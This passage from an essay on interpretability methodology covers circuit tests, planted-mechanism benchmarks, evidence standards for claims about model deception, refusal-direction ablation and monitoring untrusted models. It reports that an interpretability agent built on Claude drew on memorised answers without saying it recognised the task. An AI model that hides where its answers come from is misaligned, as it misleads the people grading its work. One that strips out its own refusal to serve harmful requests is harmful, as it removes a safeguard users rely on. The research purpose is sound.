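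- **Minimality.** Every connection should matter. To find out how much change an unnecessary connection causes, the researchers add random paths to the circuit and remove a connection from them. A connection in the original circuit fails if removing it has no more effect than that. The test corrects for the number of connections.

The tests covered six circuits, two from networks that researchers had compiled from a known program and four from trained transformers.

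| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing a sequence (compiled) | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Computing the share of x's in a text (compiled) | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Induction | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Completing Python documentation | Failed | Failed | Passed |
| Mary and John | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| Predicting a later year ("from 1973 to 19...") | Failed | Failed | Failed |

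The two circuits that failed every test come from GPT-2 small, while the induction and documentation circuits come from toy transformers. The GPT-2 circuits are not arbitrary, though, since both reproduced the model's behaviour better than random circuits with 90% of the model's connections. Shi and colleagues could also remove about half of the connections in the circuit that handles years, and a fifth of those in the Mary and John circuit, with little effect.

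Failures on these tests are more informative than passes. A circuit passes unless the data contradict it, so passing is easier with a small dataset. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often a false equivalence or independence claim would pass, so nobody yet knows how severe the tests are in Mayo's sense.

The three tests also don't check whether the circuit's name is correct. A circuit could pass all of them on prompts about lying even if its function is following instructions to give wrong answers.

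### Networks with a known mechanism

The compiled networks are useful because their builders know how they work. Mueller and colleagues did something similar for the Mary and John task by training a network to use a particular circuit. They then used AUROC to measure how well circuit-finding methods ranked that circuit's connections above the others. For GPT-2, where the true circuit is unknown, they measured how closely the circuits these methods found matched the full model's behaviour across a range of circuit sizes.

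| Method | Planted circuit: AUROC (higher is better) | GPT-2 small: distance from full model (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Patching each connection in turn | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Fast approximation to patching | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Finer approximation, in several steps | 0.81 | 0.03 |

Exact patching gave the best result on GPT-2 but ranked the planted connections worse than a random ordering did. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran it on too few examples because it is slow, and that measuring connections one at a time may not predict the effect of removing many together. The GPT-2 scores did not reveal the problem. A circuit can reproduce a model's behaviour well without containing the connections that the model uses.

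Success on a planted mechanism is weaker evidence than failure. There is little reason to trust a method elsewhere if it misses a mechanism in a small, tidy network, but a method that finds one may still fail in a large model, where mechanisms overlap and several may do the same job. Mueller and colleagues note that hand-built circuits usually perform rather simple tasks. The beliefs that Cooney and colleagues trained into Qwen models are more realistic planted concepts, but they are harder to verify.

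### Matching the claim to the evidence

Even a good test supports only certain claims. In *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort claims using Judea Pearl's ladder of causation. Their example is refusal, where a model declines to answer a harmful request.

| Rung | Sample claim | Evidence needed | What it doesn't establish |
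|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Refusal is decodable from this layer | A probe predicts refusal | That the layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Changing these activations changes how often the model refuses these prompts | Patching or steering | That this is the only mechanism, or that it works on new jailbreaks |
| Counterfactual | On this prompt, where the model complied, this change would have made it refuse | A comparison for the same prompt with everything else held fixed | That the same holds for other prompts |

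Joshi and colleagues think counterfactual claims are largely unverifiable without controlled data. That seems too pessimistic for the simplest cases, since a researcher can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed. More ambitious claims, such as what the model would have done had it not believed it was being tested, are harder to verify because no one knows exactly which activations to change.

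In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 papers with the evidence behind them. About half could be read as stronger than the method supports, for instance when a paper reports that a layer "encodes" a concept based on a probe. That figure depends on reading verbs like "encodes" as causal, and Joshi and colleagues accept that many writers use them out of convention.

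Gupta and colleagues propose three levels of evidence for research on human-like failures such as deception:

- *Behavioural:* in this setting, the model makes false statements in a given share of its responses.
- *Functional:* these statements reliably leave users with false beliefs, across different wordings and situations.
- *Causal-mechanistic:* a particular internal direction produces the false statements, and controls have ruled out other explanations.

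Only the last of these levels concerns the model's internals, so a high AUROC for a deception probe doesn't establish it. A study can establish the levels out of order, for example by identifying a narrow mechanism without showing that the behaviour harms anyone.

Arditi and colleagues (2024) found a candidate direction for refusal in several open models. When they removed it, the models stopped refusing harmful requests, while their scores on general benchmarks stayed close to normal. Gupta and colleagues cite this work as an example of causal-mechanistic evidence. It is one of the better cases of an expected concept passing a test, because general damage to the models would have lowered the benchmark scores too. But it doesn't show that refusal has no other mechanism.

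One objection to such standards is that waiting for strong evidence can be dangerous, as it was when companies and governments delayed action on tobacco and fossil fuels by asking for more research. Gupta and colleagues reply that behavioural evidence is enough to justify monitoring and further investigation. They would ask for causal-mechanistic evidence when a safety argument must hold in untested situations. On this view, a company can act on a deception probe's warning without claiming to have found deception in the activations.

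### Judging AI agents by published explanations

AI agents now do some of this work, and researchers often grade them by whether they reach the same explanations as earlier human studies. The published explanation then becomes the expected concept. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) examined this practice with an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1. The agent received a list of the components in each of six published circuits and had to work out what each component does. It ran its own patching experiments and revised its hypotheses as it went. GPT-5 compared the agent's descriptions with the published ones.

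The agent agreed with the published explanations fairly often, but the agreement was hard to interpret for several reasons.

Some of the published labels were doubtful. Earlier work had described one head in Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token, but in 150 ordinary texts the head attended most to that token only 42% of the time. An agent that reported this would lose marks for disagreeing with the published label.

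Claude had also memorised at least one answer. When asked directly, it listed the heads in GPT-2's Mary and John circuit and their functions without running any experiment. It never mentioned recognising the task during the analysis, and its descriptions usually avoided the original terminology, so a reader of its reports might not have noticed the memorisation. It could also guess a similar algorithm for another circuit that it didn't report knowing.

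To measure how much the agent relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues mixed the experimental results with randomly shuffled ones. The agent's accuracy fell substantially once the shuffled results made up more than about 70% of the mixture, so it did use the evidence. Below that level, accuracy hardly changed. The agent may have recovered the pattern despite the noise or filled the gaps from memory.

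Finally, the grading did not measure the quality of the research. A simpler system that wrote its explanation in one go from a fixed set of results scored about as well as the agent, although it could not test any of its ideas.

Haklay and colleagues propose a measure that needs no published answer. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output, so a good grouping puts interchangeable heads together. In all five tasks tested, human experts' groupings did much better than random ones. In four of the tasks, the agents' groupings scored higher the more closely they matched the experts'. The measure can detect heads that are wrongly grouped together, but not a wrong name for a correct group.

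### Whether to drop the name

Since so many problems begin with a name, one could try to search without one. The argument for unsupervised discovery goes roughly like this:

1. A test of a named concept can confirm or reject that concept, but it can't reveal one that nobody thought of.
2. Models may use concepts that don't match human ones.
3. Unsupervised methods divide up the activations without labels, so the researcher's expectations don't determine the parts.
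4. Some of these parts correspond to concepts that the model uses.
5. Researchers can find out what those concepts are by examining the parts afterwards.
6. Unsupervised discovery can therefore find the model's own concepts with less risk of confirmation bias.

The first two premises are well supported. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* acknowledges that researchers who test the wrong hypotheses about a model may miss its causal structure. The failure of carrying as an explanation and the "mine or theirs" encoding in Othello show that the natural human description can easily be wrong.

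The third premise is only partly true, because expectations also affect the choice of data. The label-free methods that Farquhar and colleagues tested found whatever varied most prominently in the prompts, including the words "Banana" and "Shed". In consistency-based search, any yes-no property also satisfies the objective. This is a drawback for someone looking for truth, but someone with no particular target might count such a finding as a discovery, though not a very useful one.

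The fourth premise faces a mathematical difficulty. An autoencoder turns an activation $x$ into features $r(x)$ and rebuilds it as $q(r(x))$. Let $a$ be any invertible way of mixing the features. A second autoencoder could use the features $a^{-1}(r(x))$ and undo the mixing when it rebuilds:

$$q\big(a(a^{-1}(r(x)))\big) = q(r(x)).$$

Two sets of features can give identical reconstructions even when a feature in one set is a blend of several in the other. Sparse autoencoders narrow the choice between such sets by penalising the total size of the features, so the features they find depend on which concepts occur together.

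Suppose one pair of features measures deception and role-play separately, and another pair measures their sum and difference, each divided by $\sqrt2$.

| Deception and role-play in the text | Penalty, separate features | Penalty, sum and difference |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 0 | 4 | 5.66 |
| 4 and 4 | 8 | 5.66 |

The penalty favours separate features when the two concepts usually occur apart, and a single feature for the combination when they always occur together. Aliasing therefore returns even though no labels are used. Joshi and colleagues make the same point about sentiment and topic, which a method can't recover separately if they always change together in the data. They argue that researchers need to know in advance which variations the data must contain.

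Sharkey and colleagues divide interpretability into three steps: decomposing a network, describing its parts and validating the descriptions. Human ideas enter by the second step. Someone who names a feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly is using a positive test, like the students in Wason's 2-4-6 task who tested their guess with triples that fit it, such as 6, 8, 10. If the top ten texts all involve deception, the label "deception" will seem right even if the feature responds to any text with a villain in it.

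Researchers check labels by using them to predict where a feature will be active in new text. However, Joshi and colleagues cite work in which such predictions scored high even for random structure, and a successful prediction is only evidence of association. A better check would include honest texts with villains and deceptive texts without them. The researcher is then testing a named concept again and needs the same kind of crossed data.

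Redwood Research raises a more radical possibility, in which people never name the internal causes of a model's actions. A program might instead compare those causes in an untrusted model with those in a weaker, trusted model, and flag structural differences. This would avoid mislabelling, but it remains a proposal, and someone would still have to decide which differences are dangerous.

Searching without labels has an advantage because it can lead researchers to concepts they would not otherwise have tested. But it doesn't make the label they choose after the search more trustworthy than one chosen beforehand.

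### When the concept is already known

When the task is to find a known concept, comparisons from 2025 favour methods that start from its name. In MIB, Mueller and colleagues tried to isolate particular variables by patching. DAS used the hypothesis to learn its directions, while the other methods used it only to select among ready-made units, either single entries of the activation or sparse-autoencoder features. The table shows how often the patched model gave the predicted answer, averaged over layers.

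| Variable and model | DAS | Single entries | Sparse-autoencoder features | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the right option, Gemma 2 2B | 77% | 63% | 51% | 44% |
| Position of the right option, Llama 3.1 8B | 77% | 66% | 58% | 46% |
| A city's continent, Gemma 2 2B | 75% | 66% | 64% | 48% |
| A city's continent, Llama 3.1 8B | 75% | 68% | 64% | 53% |

Sparse-autoencoder features did no better than the raw entries of the activation, which nobody had designed to be interpretable. Mueller and colleagues point out that in AxBench, a benchmark for steering, simple methods had also outperformed sparse autoencoders. Kantamneni and colleagues' comparison of classifiers gave a similar result. Joshi and colleagues add that in that comparison, probes on sparse-autoencoder features also failed when the test data differed from the training data, so the cleaner features did not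 generalise better, as had been hoped.

Part of DAS's lead is expected because it trains directly on the score that the benchmark reports. The whole activation is also at a disadvantage here, because patching it changes things that should stay the same. But single entries matched or beat sparse-autoencoder features under the same handicap. If a company already knows that it wants to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, these results give it little reason to replace a probe with an autoencoder.

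These benchmarks can't measure how well unsupervised methods find concepts that no one has thought of, which is their main attraction, because each task begins with a variable that someone has already named. Testing that would require networks with a planted mechanism that the researchers studying them haven't been told about.
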